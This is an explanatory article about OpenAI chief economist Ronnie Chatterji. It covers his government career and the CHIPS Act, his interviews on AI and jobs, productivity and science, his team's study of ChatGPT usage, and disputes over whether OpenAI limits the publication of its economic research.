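# Ronnie Chatterji's interviews and talks on the economics of AI

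## How did Chatterji move from government to OpenAI, and where has he spoken?

Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, a professor of business and public policy at Duke University, is an American economist who studies innovation and entrepreneurship. He was a staff economist under President Barack Obama, and under President Joe Biden he coordinated the rollout of the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing in the United States. In October 2024 he became the first chief economist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

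Since joining OpenAI, he has given many interviews, podcasts and talks about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect economic growth, scientific research and jobs. He often uses examples from government and the classroom. OpenAI has a large stake in the questions he discusses.

### From Duke to the White House and back

Chatterji studied economics at Cornell, earned a doctorate at Berkeley's Haas School of Business and worked as a financial analyst at Goldman Sachs, according to his Duke University faculty page, *Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, Ph.D*. He joined Duke's Fuqua School of Business in 2006 and gained tenure in 2014. He took his first government job in 2010 as a senior economist at the Council of Economic Advisers, the small White House staff that gives the president economic analysis. He stayed a year and a half, according to Duke Today's *Watching History Up Close* (2012), and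 then went back to teaching.

In 2020 he ran for state treasurer of North Carolina. He won the primary but lost the general election, in which he received more than two million votes. The next year he became chief economist of the Commerce Department, advising the secretary on competitiveness, innovation and trade. From September 2022 to August 2023, according to NBC Washington's *Meet OpenAI's first chief economist*, he was acting deputy director of the National Economic Council, which coordinates the president's economic policy. During that period he served as White House CHIPS coordinator.

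Accounts of the law cite either $280 billion or $52 billion. The larger figure covers the whole act, much of which concerns scientific research in general. The smaller one covers only the semiconductor money, which Stratechery's *An Interview with Dan Kim and Hassan Khan About CHIPS* breaks down into $39 billion for factories on US soil and $13 billion for research and workforce training. It excludes a 25% tax credit for manufacturing equipment. The CHIPS Program Office at the Commerce Department, not Chatterji, handed out the grants. But he was at Commerce when Congress passed the law, and Duke Today's *Betting on Made-in-America Computer Chips* (2023) credits him with a key role in crafting it and carrying it out.

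Chatterji returned to Duke from the White House in the fall of 2023. On November 3, he took part in a half-day public event there on lessons from the first year of the CHIPS and Science Act. In advertising the event, Duke Today's *Leaders in Government, Business, Academia to Examine Results of CHIPS and Science Act* (2023) presented the act as a test of industrial policy, or government support for particular domestic industries. He started as an economist at OpenAI about fourteen months after leaving his last government post.

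### The appointment

OpenAI (2024) announced on October 22, 2024, that it had hired Chatterji. He would study how AI affects growth and job creation, how building AI infrastructure affects the world economy, where the labor market is heading over the longer term, and how workers can benefit. The company hoped the research would help governments prepare for both gains and difficulties, and expected it to help OpenAI serve developers and business customers.

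Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary who then sat on OpenAI's board, endorsed Chatterji's appointment. He likened AI to electricity and said that Chatterji's understanding of the economy would guide the company in building tools that "fuel growth." Summers was not a neutral judge, since the two men had worked together in the Obama White House, as Cade Metz noted in the New York Times article *OpenAI Hires Former White House Official as Its Chief Economist*.

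In an interview with Metz for that article, Chatterji said the country would need "big investment from both the public and the private sector" to put AI infrastructure in place and stay competitive. He added that the technology's developers had to spread its benefits evenly and avoid the kind of divides that earlier technologies had created. By then, OpenAI had spent months negotiating with investors, chipmakers and governments over new chip plants and data centers. Metz wrote that Chatterji's knowledge of the CHIPS program and his political contacts could help the company get the computing power it wanted.

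Metz also compared OpenAI with Google, which hired the Berkeley economist Hal Varian in 2002. Varian helped design the auctions through which Google sells advertising, then shaped its strategy and public policy for two decades. His early memos became an issue in the Justice Department's antitrust suit against the company. His career suggests that a corporate chief economist can do much besides research. Chatterji's background is closer to Varian's later work on strategy and policy than to auction design.

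### How he explains the move, and what he took from CHIPS

Chatterji first encountered ChatGPT by accident in 2023, when a White House intern read him a poem full of niche references. He was amused, then learned that the chatbot had written it. This explains his curiosity about AI better than it explains his move to OpenAI. The Duke Chronicle, the university's student newspaper, opened its profile of him with this story, and Polis, a politics center at Duke, reposted that opening as *Inaugural OpenAI chief economist, Duke professor Ronnie Chatterji reflects on impact of AI*.

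He came closer to explaining the move in 2026, on *The Bridge Ep 018, Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI*, a podcast from the investment platform iCapital. When OpenAI approached him, his wife asked what an AI laboratory wanted with an economist. He answered that people inside the company were convinced AI would have a large effect on the economy and wanted to know how and where, and that they wanted someone who knew universities, public policy and business. When he asked whether there was a job description, they told him, in effect, "you write the job description." This is a plausible enough motive for joining, but he was telling the story almost two years later, as the company's representative, and he did not mention what else might have drawn him.

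Chatterji mentions the CHIPS program more often in his explanations. In the same podcast he described it as a break with his training. Graduate school had taught him to look to markets and incentives, such as entrepreneurs, deep capital markets and a culture that welcomes new things, and he took that approach under Obama. By the time he returned to government, he said, both parties had concluded that some technologies mattered so much to national security, and needed so much capital, that the old approach was inadequate. He included generative AI among them, along with quantum computing, synthetic biology and new forms of energy. He had barely studied industrial policy himself, and when he called his old professors for advice, he found that most research on it came from an earlier era.

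Chatterji stresses labor as the practical difficulty. By his figure, the United States made 0% of its advanced semiconductors before the act, and it had not attempted this kind of manufacturing on such a scale for a long time. Potential recruits need to be told what a fab (a chip factory) is and what working in a clean room involves, and they need training and jobs within commuting distance. He agreed with his interviewer that money alone does not solve this. He raises the same concern about retraining whenever he talks about AI and work.

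He judges the program a success so far because it has continued across administrations and companies are building more capacity in the United States. Both are weak tests of whether it was worth the cost. A subsidy may survive a change of president because the factories bring jobs to politically important districts. New capacity alone does not show what the country paid for each plant, or how many of the plants companies would have built anyway. Chatterji is also judging a program that he helped to run.

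At a symposium on responsible AI at Duke in March 2025, he connected the CHIPS Act directly to AI. He said the pandemic's chip shortages had made him see dependence on Taiwan as a security problem, and that the response to them had alerted him to "deep technology," meaning fields where breakthroughs need years of investment in infrastructure (The Duke Chronicle, *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun, industry leaders talk future of AI*, 2025). Columbia Business School's account of a talk he gave at the school also discussed the act alongside current debates over energy, data centers and advanced chips.

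This is also the argument OpenAI would want its chief economist to make. That does not make it wrong, and his work on semiconductors gives him better grounds for it than most. But the case for subsidizing chips rested on the concentration of production in Taiwan. To extend it to data centers, one would need to show that private investors would build too few of them or build them in the wrong places.

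At the Duke symposium, he also said that purely technological thinkers underestimate how slowly organizations change, which he called a "blind spot." Some forecasts from his own industry predict faster change.

Working in government also got Chatterji used to arguing with people from outside economics. At an OpenAI event in 2025, participants asked why a chief economist was dealing with geopolitics. He replied, in the session posted as *Thinking Machines & AI Economics* (2025), that in the administration he had often sat across from generals and intelligence officials. In those meetings, he said, an economist talks about externalities (costs or benefits that fall on third parties) while the other side talks about existential risks. He thought economists needed to learn to hold that conversation and admitted that their discipline was still catching up.

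Chatterji also discussed his government experience on TechSurge's *Blueprint for an AI Future*, a podcast episode for technology investors released on June 5, 2025. Sriram Viswanathan, a founding partner of the venture capital firm Celesta Capital, asked him about jobs, schooling, Europe's AI rules and competition with China. They spent about four minutes on the vision behind the CHIPS Act and its implementation, then turned to investment in AI. TechSurge drew heavily on his government record to promote the episode, billing him as an "architect of the CHIPS Act" and promising lessons for American competitiveness.

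### The appearances of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI posted the *Thinking Machines* session on April 23, 2025, but OpenAI's *Virtual* (2025) advertised that evening as a watch party for an earlier, all-day event at the company's San Francisco office. At the event, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown mentioned GPT-4.5, a model released in late February, and described another model, o3, as still unreleased. Since o3 came out in mid-April, the session was recorded between late February and mid-April. Posting dates for other sessions of the OpenAI Forum, the company's series of public talks, come mostly from OpenAI's *The Future of Work* (2025), and dates for Duke University's own items come from the university's *Aaron Chatterji*.

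Some of the hosts also have ties to Chatterji or OpenAI. Duke is his longtime employer and has a research partnership with OpenAI. Duke Today's *Duke Partners With OpenAI, Other Universities To Find Best Uses For AI* (2025) names Chatterji and David Hoffman, a professor at Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, as the partnership's leaders. Hoffman later moderated the Sanford School's fireside chat with Chatterji and two other OpenAI employees. In *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, Duke's business school interviewed Chatterji about his own study. A Forum session in September 2025 covered OpenAI's new certifications and job platform, and OpenAI's summary presents the company as a "solution-builder."

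Chatterji has also spoken for universities less closely connected to him. In UNSW BusinessThink's *AI won't take your job (yet)*, the dean of a Sydney business school asked him directly whether AI investment was a bubble. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) hosted him as a seminar speaker, and MIT carries his episode of a management podcast.

| Date | Venue | Host or interviewer | Main subject | Kind of host |
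|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The New York Times | Cade Metz | Appointment; AI infrastructure | Press |
| By November 5, 2024 | The Duke Chronicle, profile | Student newspaper | CHIPS and the new job | Press |
| Late February to mid-April 2025 (posted April 23) | OpenAI Forum, San Francisco | OpenAI | Geopolitics and AI | OpenAI |
| March 2025 | Responsible AI Symposium | Duke | Forecasts; slow organizations | Duke |
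| By April 8, 2025 | Sanford fireside chat | David Hoffman | Education, work, discovery | Duke |
| May 12, 2025 | Seminar | Stanford Digital Economy Lab | AI and the economy | University |
| June 5, 2025 | TechSurge podcast | Sriram Viswanathan | Jobs, infrastructure, CHIPS | Investor |
| June 5, 2025 (posted) | OpenAI Forum | OpenAI, with Karin Kimbrough of LinkedIn | Labor market | OpenAI |
| Mid-2025 | OpenAI Podcast | Andrew Mayne | AI and jobs | OpenAI |
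| About July 2025 | UNSW Business School, Sydney | Frederik Anseel | Adoption, jobs, investment | University |
| July 31, 2025 | OpenAI Forum | OpenAI, with Joseph Fuller of Harvard | Managing and training workers | OpenAI |
| September 4, 2025 (posted) | OpenAI Forum | Mark Murray | Skills and certifications | OpenAI |
| September 17, 2025 (posted) | OpenAI Forum | OpenAI | How people use ChatGPT | OpenAI |
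| About fall 2025 | Fuqua Insights podcast | Duke's business school | The same ChatGPT study | Duke |
| December 5, 2025 | Blue Chair Conversations, video | Duke | Technology and relationships | Duke |
| December 8, 2025 | *Me, Myself, and AI* podcast | MIT Sloan Management Review | Science and growth | University |

OpenAI or Duke hosted ten of the sixteen interviews and talks. A friendly host makes it less likely that anyone will challenge a weak answer, though it does not make an answer false.

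### Four terms, and his father's computer

Much of what Chatterji says about work concerns whether a technology complements workers, making their work more valuable, or substitutes for them by doing the work instead. His favored example is his father, who was also an economist. Chatterji told central bankers at Sintra, Portugal, in 2026 that his father put a personal computer in his office in 1985. Until then, his father had used punch cards on a mainframe in a big room to run regressions, a basic statistical method for relating one quantity to others. Now he could run them at his desk. The Star's *AI won't be substitute for human workers, OpenAI economist says* reports Chatterji's conclusion that, over time, the computer complemented his father's work and made him more productive.

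The example is fair for economists, whose work computers complemented, but it leaves out the people who punched cards for a living. Computers substituted for those workers, and their occupation almost disappeared as desktop machines and terminals spread.

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. It does not by itself show whether the job will shrink. Chatterji's father had a job that was highly exposed to the personal computer, and the job survived. Metz cited an estimate, from a paper that OpenAI researchers helped to write, that AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of 80% of American workers, and half or more of the tasks of 19%. These are estimates of how many tasks AI could affect, though readers easily mistake them for forecasts of unemployment. A bookkeeper and a research economist could have the same score and quite different prospects.

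Productivity is output per unit of input, usually per hour worked. At Columbia, Chatterji distinguished it from the boost that data center spending gives GDP, which can come before AI has made anyone more productive. His father's computer counted as investment the day he bought it, but the productivity gain came later, when it was used to run regressions.

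## What does Chatterji say an economist does inside an AI company?

In July 2025, Chatterji told OpenAI Podcast host Andrew Mayne that his biggest task at OpenAI was to develop indicators of where the economy is going and to explain them to people all over the world. Economists at technology companies usually work on pricing and on A/B tests, experiments that show two versions of a product to different groups of users. Chatterji's job includes some of that work, but he says OpenAI did not design the job mainly for that.

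An indicator is a regularly updated figure that shows a change early, as weekly claims for unemployment benefits do for the job market. Chatterji wants his indicators to help people decide where to put their time and money, but he does not promise much precision. When Mayne asked what career advice he gave his children, Chatterji said he could predict their job titles no better than his parents could have predicted his. That uncertainty limits what the indicators can do. Data on how people use AI today are a weak guide to the job market in four years, which is what a student choosing a degree needs to know about.

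### Three questions and a handoff

Chatterji starts by studying which industries AI will change first, and by how much, so that workers can plan careers and businesses can spot opportunities. He also wants to know which countries and regions it will affect most. His third concern is how to explain the findings to people, which he said academic economists tend to leave until the end.

Chatterji's interest in places comes from the manufacturing hubs of the upper Midwest, where an earlier economic transition did damage that lasted for decades. National figures can hide this kind of harm. If a town of 20,000 people loses its main employer, the national unemployment rate barely moves. Regional early warnings might let governments send help before people leave and the tax base shrinks.

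OpenAI's records are better suited to the question about industries than to the one about places. They show where people use ChatGPT, but the job losses may happen somewhere else. If a bank in New York replaces an outside call center with software, the usage appears in New York, while the layoffs might happen in Omaha or Manila.

Chatterji described his work with Lightcap as "almost a handoff." Lightcap's side finds out what customers want, builds it and puts it into use, and Chatterji's team then studies what happens. Their example was programming, where Lightcap hoped AI tools would make engineers five or ten times as productive, not just 10% more. Chatterji would then study how an engineer's job changes, what she can do that she couldn't before, and what her employer gains.

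His second example was from education. OpenAI had supplied its tools to California State University, and he was working with administrators and researchers there on how to prepare students for job interviews and follow their careers afterward. Such a study would be valuable because records of ChatGPT use don't show whether a student got the job. But before he had any data, Chatterji said he hoped to find that access had "made a huge difference." To show that, he would need to compare the students with similar ones who lacked access, which he did not mention doing. He would also be evaluating his own company's product at one of its customers.

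In the handoff Chatterji described, the economist gets involved after the company has decided to release a product. He can report on the product's effects, but nothing in that arrangement gives him a say in whether or how fast the company deploys it.

Some effects are also hard to measure. Lightcap asked what happens to the economy when people manage their health better or learn more. Chatterji added that people who have dropped out of the workforce might return with coaching or counseling they can't afford now. He said he would try to measure this, and that economists should include it when they weigh AI's benefits and harms, even without good numbers. That is fair if they also include harms that are hard to measure, such as young workers who never get a first job and so never learn a trade.

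### Why an economist was discussing national security

Chatterji led the geopolitics group at the event recorded in *Thinking Machines & AI Economics*, an OpenAI Forum session posted in April 2025. He said he had used the group for "free consulting" on what OpenAI should do. Participants wondered whether somebody else at OpenAI was supposed to handle national security. He recalled his meetings with generals in government and replied that OpenAI did have a geopolitical team, but that many of its questions were fundamentally economic.

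The group disagreed over "democratic AI." Some participants wanted OpenAI to distinguish democratic from autocratic AI and to build democratic values into its products, and Chatterji said many people inside the company agreed. Others warned that if OpenAI accepted a divided world, it could lose access to talented people and credibility in countries where it was trying to gain trust. Chatterji said he took the warning seriously, but he did not choose between the two positions. He also did not explain what would make a model democratic. Without a definition, the phrase may mean little more than that a company from a democracy built the model.

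They also discussed cheaper models, a pressing subject after the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Chatterji asked whether a country should accept a model that performed 60% as well as the best one if it cost much less, since the country might struggle to build a competitive industry on a weaker model. He said Europeans were having this discussion, and he connected it with French President Emmanuel Macron's announcement of a large investment in AI infrastructure, partly funded by Gulf sovereign wealth funds.

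The 60% was only an illustration. A model that trails the frontier may be good enough to sort a tax office's mail but useless for designing a drug, so a country could use different models for different work. Chatterji also asked what the choice would mean for OpenAI, which makes its money from frontier models. An economist in his position studies a market in which his employer is one of the main sellers.

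Other groups at the event worked on problems closer to ordinary economic research. One wanted to improve exposure scores by adding each task's economic value, its complexity and the consequences of getting it wrong. A score that only counts tasks gives drafting an email the same weight as checking a drug dose. Hemanth Asirvatham, a young member of Chatterji's team, reported on ways to use language models as research instruments, such as sorting political speeches by ideology or helping find what in a police report predicts an arrest. His group also considered using AI to simulate opinion polls, though he said research on how well AI preferences match human ones is "still pretty nascent."

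### The team and the people he wants to hire

OpenAI had economic researchers before it had a chief economist. They belonged to AGI Readiness, a team that worked on preparing for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most human intellectual work. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI broke up the team and reassigned its economic research group in October 2024, the same week it announced Chatterji's appointment.

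Chatterji told iCapital in 2026 that he first asked chief economists at other companies for advice, which was useful but not quite what he needed. He then organized his staff into three "pods." One studies jobs, another studies how businesses adopt AI, and the third works on what he calls the AGI economy, meaning questions that economists have not yet thought to ask.

He talked about recruitment in an August 2026 interview with Business Insider. According to a summary by AskFuzz, he led about a dozen people, including economists, data scientists, and former teachers and government workers, and planned to hire more. He wanted people who could find important problems without waiting for an assignment and would consider who might benefit from the answer. He called the pace of AI innovation at OpenAI "a little insane" and warned that research could soon be out of date. A German notice of the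 interview, *OpenAI-Chefökonom sucht Mitarbeiter für einen Job, der sich ständig verändert* (2026), leads with his remark that people have to be comfortable with being uncomfortable.

Chatterji gave recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, as an example of a topic that had quickly become important. It is very different from pricing and product tests. Studying it would also require OpenAI's economists to assess their own colleagues' work, since the company is trying to speed up its research with AI.

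### What the team can see and outsiders cannot

The job's main professional attraction is the data. OpenAI's advertisement for an economist with up to five years' experience after a doctorate offers "novel, large-scale datasets." Chatterji told iCapital that his team can publish information that governments do not have. Official surveys usually ask firms whether they use AI, so a firm where three people try a chatbot and one that has rebuilt its accounting around AI can both answer yes. OpenAI can see how much each customer uses its products, and he thinks this depth of use now matters more than the number of firms that have started using AI.

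He gave an example from a report on business customers, in which the top 10% of firms used about eight times as many tokens per user as the median firm, up from about twice as many. Tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, measure how much work people give it. No government survey could have picked up this gap widening so quickly. His team also studied OpenAI itself and found that its finance, legal and marketing staff took about four months to catch up with its engineers in using AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

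Yet OpenAI sells tokens, so a firm that uses eight times as many is a better customer whether or not it is more productive. Chatterji acknowledged that it was too early to say whether heavier use would bring higher returns. OpenAI's employees are also an unusual test case because they work beside the people who build the tools.

Two outside economists, Daniel Rock and Gregor Schubert, joined Chatterji and a colleague on an April 2026 panel. According to OpenAI, they argued that its usage data can give a more grounded picture of the job market than exposure scores alone. That seems right, since the data record what people do with AI, while exposure scores estimate what they could do with it. But outsiders generally have to take the figures on trust, because they cannot read the private conversations to check how OpenAI classified them, or see any results the company decided not to publish.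 The data also don't cover people who use a competitor's model.

Chatterji would like all the AI laboratories to work with the government on shared, more timely measures of AI use. These would cover the competitors missing from a single company's data. But independent researchers could check the results only if the laboratories also let them work with the underlying data, under rules that protect users' privacy.

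### Research or advocacy?

In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms, such as job losses, and that at least two members of the economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had spoken at the Forum event that spring. He left in September, frustrated by limits on what he could publish, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). In his farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company.

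The charge became harsher as other outlets repeated it. Landymore wrote of a "propaganda arm" in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, a stronger phrase than the words eWeek quotes from the message. Both outlets link the second departure to the same dispute, but neither names the person or gives their reasons for leaving.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to Cunningham's departure in an internal message. He wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that it was more than a research institution. Because it puts AI into the world, he wrote, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes." Landymore adds that Kwon wanted the company to build solutions as well as publish research. Rob Friedlander, a spokesperson, publicly denied that OpenAI suppressed research. He said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji, and that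 the team analyzed both AI's benefits and where "societal impacts or disruptions may arise."

Kwon has a point that a company should help with problems it causes, but it can also publish the bad news, which other people need in order to act. Chatterji gave Mayne much the same reason for his own job, saying that people make better decisions when they have good information. A town that hears about coming layoffs only after OpenAI has devised a remedy has lost time it could have used to act. Friedlander also leaves part of the complaint unanswered, because a team can publish more every year and still omit the findings that would hurt the company.

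Chatterji's reporting line adds to the worry. He answers to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a veteran of political damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. The economists' boss is therefore responsible for how governments and the public see OpenAI, though this does not prove that Lehane's office altered any research. An earlier complaint dates from before Chatterji could have had much influence. Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, wrote when he left in October 2024 that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about because so many people reviewed OpenAI's output.

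Cunningham does not seem to have disowned his work there. He still lists among his papers the team's study of how people use ChatGPT, which he wrote with Chatterji and others, though Landymore presents it as suspiciously favorable to OpenAI. Cunningham's objection therefore seems to have been about what the team could publish, not the accuracy of its published numbers. He now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, where his subjects include recursive self-improvement, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*.

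OpenAI's economists have since published some unwelcome results, including an estimate that 18% of jobs are at high near-term risk from AI, as National Review reported in *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*. A team that existed only to reassure people would probably not have published that estimate. Employees can also sometimes publish their own views. Asirvatham and a colleague, Elliott Mokski, published an essay on OpenAI's website, *The future of the firm*, with a note that it expressed their views and not the company's.

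Other OpenAI publications still mix research with the company's program. *The AI jobs transition framework*, which opens with a note from Chatterji, promotes the company's industrial policy proposals and its plan to keep deploying more advanced models so that more people can take part in the AI economy. The proposed response to disruption therefore includes more of OpenAI's own product.

The team set out its standards in OpenAI's *The "How" and "Why"*. It promises to inform but "not overclaim," says it cannot be the "sole source of truth," and names the US Department of Labor and the World Bank among its partners. The post does not specify who can stop a paper from coming out. The team would do more to address Cunningham's complaint if it promised to publish certain indicators on fixed dates, whatever they show, because outsiders would notice a missing one.

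## What does Chatterji expect AI to do for growth, productivity and science?

Chatterji finds it hard to say what AI will do to the economy because predictions differ so widely. In March 2025, he said that some Nobel laureates expected an effect on GDP "in the low single digits," while other economists expected "double-digit growth" (D'Monte 2025, *Still figuring out how AI will move through the economy*, in the Indian newspaper Mint). He gave no figure of his own, but he was optimistic because he had watched the models improve a great deal in only two months.

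Low estimates of AI's effect on the economy usually describe the total over a decade, while high ones describe growth in a single year, so the gap between them is larger than it first appears. If AI makes the economy 2% larger after ten years, it adds about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. An economy that grows 10% every year is about 2.6 times its original size after ten years.

### What the low and high forecasts assume

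Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024, published the best-known low estimate that year in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would change by the average saving on each. About 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value, were exposed to AI. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI cut labor costs by about 27% on such tasks, and since labor is only part of the cost, the total saving was about 15%. That gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade:

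0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.007

He expected GDP to rise by roughly 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, with some extra investment. He left out AI's effect on scientific discovery because he did not expect it to matter much in that time.

The high forecasts depend on that effect. New ideas seem to get harder to find, so countries need more and more researchers to keep growing. Suppose the number of researchers has to rise 3% a year to keep productivity rising 1% a year. Productivity growth of 10% would then take 30% more researchers every year, which no population can supply. If AI systems could do the research, companies could add researchers by adding computers, and some of the discoveries would lead to better computers and better AI. The argument is weaker if research also needs things that are harder to add, such as laboratory time or patients for a drug trial.

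Chatterji makes the same distinction. In the Me, Myself, and AI podcast episode *Science, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (December 2025), he called faster innovation and science "almost a requirement" for the transformative growth that many people predict. Savings on everyday office work would not be enough. Two months later, in the same podcast's *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026), Acemoglu was still skeptical. He argued that current incentives push companies toward automation, when they should be creating new tasks that complement human skills.

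### Spending first, productivity later

Data center spending gives GDP an early boost through what Chatterji calls the "CapEx channel," short for capital expenditure. In 2026 he told iCapital that estimates of its recent contribution to US GDP ranged from about a quarter of a percent to 1%. Imports could explain part of that range. For example, if an American company spends $10 billion on a data center and $6 billion of it goes to chips made in Taiwan, US GDP rises by only $4 billion.

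Chatterji expects productivity gains to come later because AI is a general-purpose technology, one that changes most industries, usually after a long delay. With electricity, for example, factory owners who replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the factory around the flow of work. Chatterji thinks companies will likewise have to rethink workflows, roles and incentives, according to *Distinguished Speakers in AI*, Columbia Business School's February 18, 2026 account of his talk there.

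He expects small firms to adopt AI faster than large ones because they can build their work around it from the start. A large company has to replace old systems, protect its reputation and get thousands of employees to adopt it.

At Columbia, Chatterji suggested that the gap between how transformative AI feels and what the statistics show is evidence of this delay. That is weak evidence, because the same gap would appear if AI were less useful than people hope. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy discussed a 2026 survey of nearly 6,000 executives in which eight in ten organizations had seen no effect from AI on productivity or employment. Both explanations fit that result. A better test would compare companies that have reorganized around AI with similar companies that have only bought subscriptions. If Chatterji is right, the reorganized companies should become more productive than the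 others well before national productivity rises.

He told iCapital about one early sign, a finding by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that some firms in its district were reporting productivity gains. He described these as case-by-case reports, and firms that have just paid for a new technology may be inclined to think it works.

### Capability overhang

Chatterji also blames the delay on what he calls "capability overhang," the gap between what AI systems can do and what most people use them for. He told Mayne in July 2025 that he often meets people who say they use ChatGPT religiously but have never heard of deep research, a feature that searches many sources and writes a report. He said at Columbia that a few power users inside companies get far more out of AI than the average employee. He thinks managers should close that gap by training people and turning one employee's discovery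 into a routine for everyone.

Training works if employees don't know what the tools can do. But some may know and have decided that checking the output takes longer than doing the work themselves. An accountant who has to verify every figure in an AI-written report may save no time, and training the accountant won't change that until the model makes fewer mistakes. Chatterji's term "overhang" covers both situations, so a large overhang does not necessarily mean that a large productivity gain is available.

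### The value that GDP leaves out

Chatterji thinks official figures also miss much of what AI is already worth to people. GDP leaves out consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. On Me, Myself, and AI, he described asking ChatGPT to find him jeans that looked cool, but not too cool for his age. He bought the two pairs it suggested. GDP includes the price of the jeans but not the value he got from avoiding a shopping trip.

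In his interview with the Fuqua School of Business, Chatterji suggested measuring this value by asking how much people would pay to get ChatGPT back if someone turned it off. He cited an estimate of about $100 billion a year from a team led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The school also reports that Americans would want nearly $100 a month to give up AI tools. At $1,200 a year each, about 83 million people would account for the $100 billion.

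People usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, so how researchers ask the question can change the answer a lot. $100 billion is only about a third of one percent of US GDP. That is a large benefit from a product that many people use for free, but it would have to keep rising quickly to make much difference to growth.

### What people use ChatGPT for

Chatterji's best evidence about everyday use comes from his own team. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, tracks use of the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. Six of the seven authors, including Chatterji, had OpenAI affiliations. The seventh, David Deming, is a labor economist at Harvard.

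OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* says the analysis covered 1.5 million conversations. To protect users' privacy, the team did not read the conversations. Software removed personal details, and a language model then sorted each message into categories, such as whether it concerned work. The team tested this method on a public collection of chats by comparing the model's labels with those of human readers. *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), an economics blog post, praised the team's detailed explanation of its privacy measures and noted that the team's ties to OpenAI had given it privileged access to the data.

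By mid-2025, more than 700 million people a week were sending ChatGPT over 18 billion messages, or about 26 each. The share unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, although work use also grew. Chatterji told Fuqua that 27% struck him as a high share of work use for a consumer app, though many commentators thought it was low. He pointed out that it would sound remarkable if someone said 30% of what people did on TikTok or Netflix was for work.

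Deming suggested dividing ChatGPT messages into asking, doing and expressing. Asking means seeking information or advice, as when a student wonders which courses to take. Doing means requesting a finished piece of work, such as an email or code. Expressing covers messages with neither purpose, such as greetings. About half of all messages were asking and 40% were doing, and users rated the answers to their questions more highly than the finished work.

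Chatterji concludes that people mostly treat ChatGPT as an adviser, like a friend or mentor. This is true of the whole sample, but more than half of the work-related messages asked ChatGPT to do a task. Writing made up 40% of work-related messages. Much of it was editing or summarizing text that users supplied, so it is unclear how much of the work ChatGPT took over. Chatterji warned Fuqua that many more memos and Slack messages might not make an office more productive.

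The sample also leaves out much of the use that matters most for productivity. It covers only consumer accounts, so it excludes ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, the Codex programming tool and software that developers build on OpenAI's models. A company that automates its invoices would probably use one of those. The data also end before AI agents became common in offices. Chatterji acknowledged these limits and said repeating the study in six months might produce different proportions.

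### The corridor of doors

Chatterji hopes AI will speed up growth mainly by advancing science. As a graduate student, he wondered why economists should study science, and concluded that it is an ingredient of innovation, which drives economic growth. A better research tool could therefore matter much more for growth than one that helps people write emails.

Chatterji pictures a young scientist in an endless corridor with doors on both sides, each leading to a field she could spend her life on. She has to choose early because the choice determines which laboratory she joins and which skills she learns, and switching is hard after a couple of postdoctoral jobs. AI could let her look behind many doors before she commits to one.

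When Sam Ransbotham, the host of Me, Myself, and AI, asked what looking behind a door would mean in practice, Chatterji described a room with a pile of papers, a half-finished jigsaw puzzle and perhaps another door leading to a different field. AI could suggest which pieces to combine, help test the combinations and help scale up those that work. This is attractive because a thousand ideas can form almost half a million pairs, far more than any research group could try.

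He also hopes that AI will help scientists share tacit knowledge, the things they know but find hard to explain. If two researchers worked with the same AI system, it could keep track of what each had tried and point out connections between their projects.

AI could help scientists choose a project, as in the corridor image, but they would still have to carry it out. If choosing takes a fifth of the time needed to develop a drug, choosing instantly would still leave the other four-fifths. Better choices could help more than faster ones. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so if AI raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs.

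Mayne raised this problem in July 2025, pointing out that drug discovery still depends on laboratory work and clinical trials. Chatterji replied that expert judgment would become more important, and that AI could also improve the trials, including their sample sizes and how they enroll patients. But part of the delay comes from waiting to see whether patients get better, and more computing power does not shorten that wait.

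Ransbotham asked how likely AI was to help discover something as important as electricity. Chatterji thought it possible but would not give a percentage, and said people should plan for either outcome. He was optimistic mainly because AI's scores had risen steeply on tests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Ransbotham objected that a score cannot rise above 100%, and that researchers tend to solve the easy problems first. Chatterji partly agreed, and thought that fitting models to the rules and institutions of a field such as medicine could be almost as hard as making them smarter.

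### Small firms and farmers

Many poorer countries have plenty of tiny businesses and a few large ones but little in between, a gap economists call the "missing middle." Chatterji told Mayne that owners often lack the advice they need to grow. An AI agent that understood the basics of the restaurant business could suggest changing a dish on the menu or hiring a sales representative.

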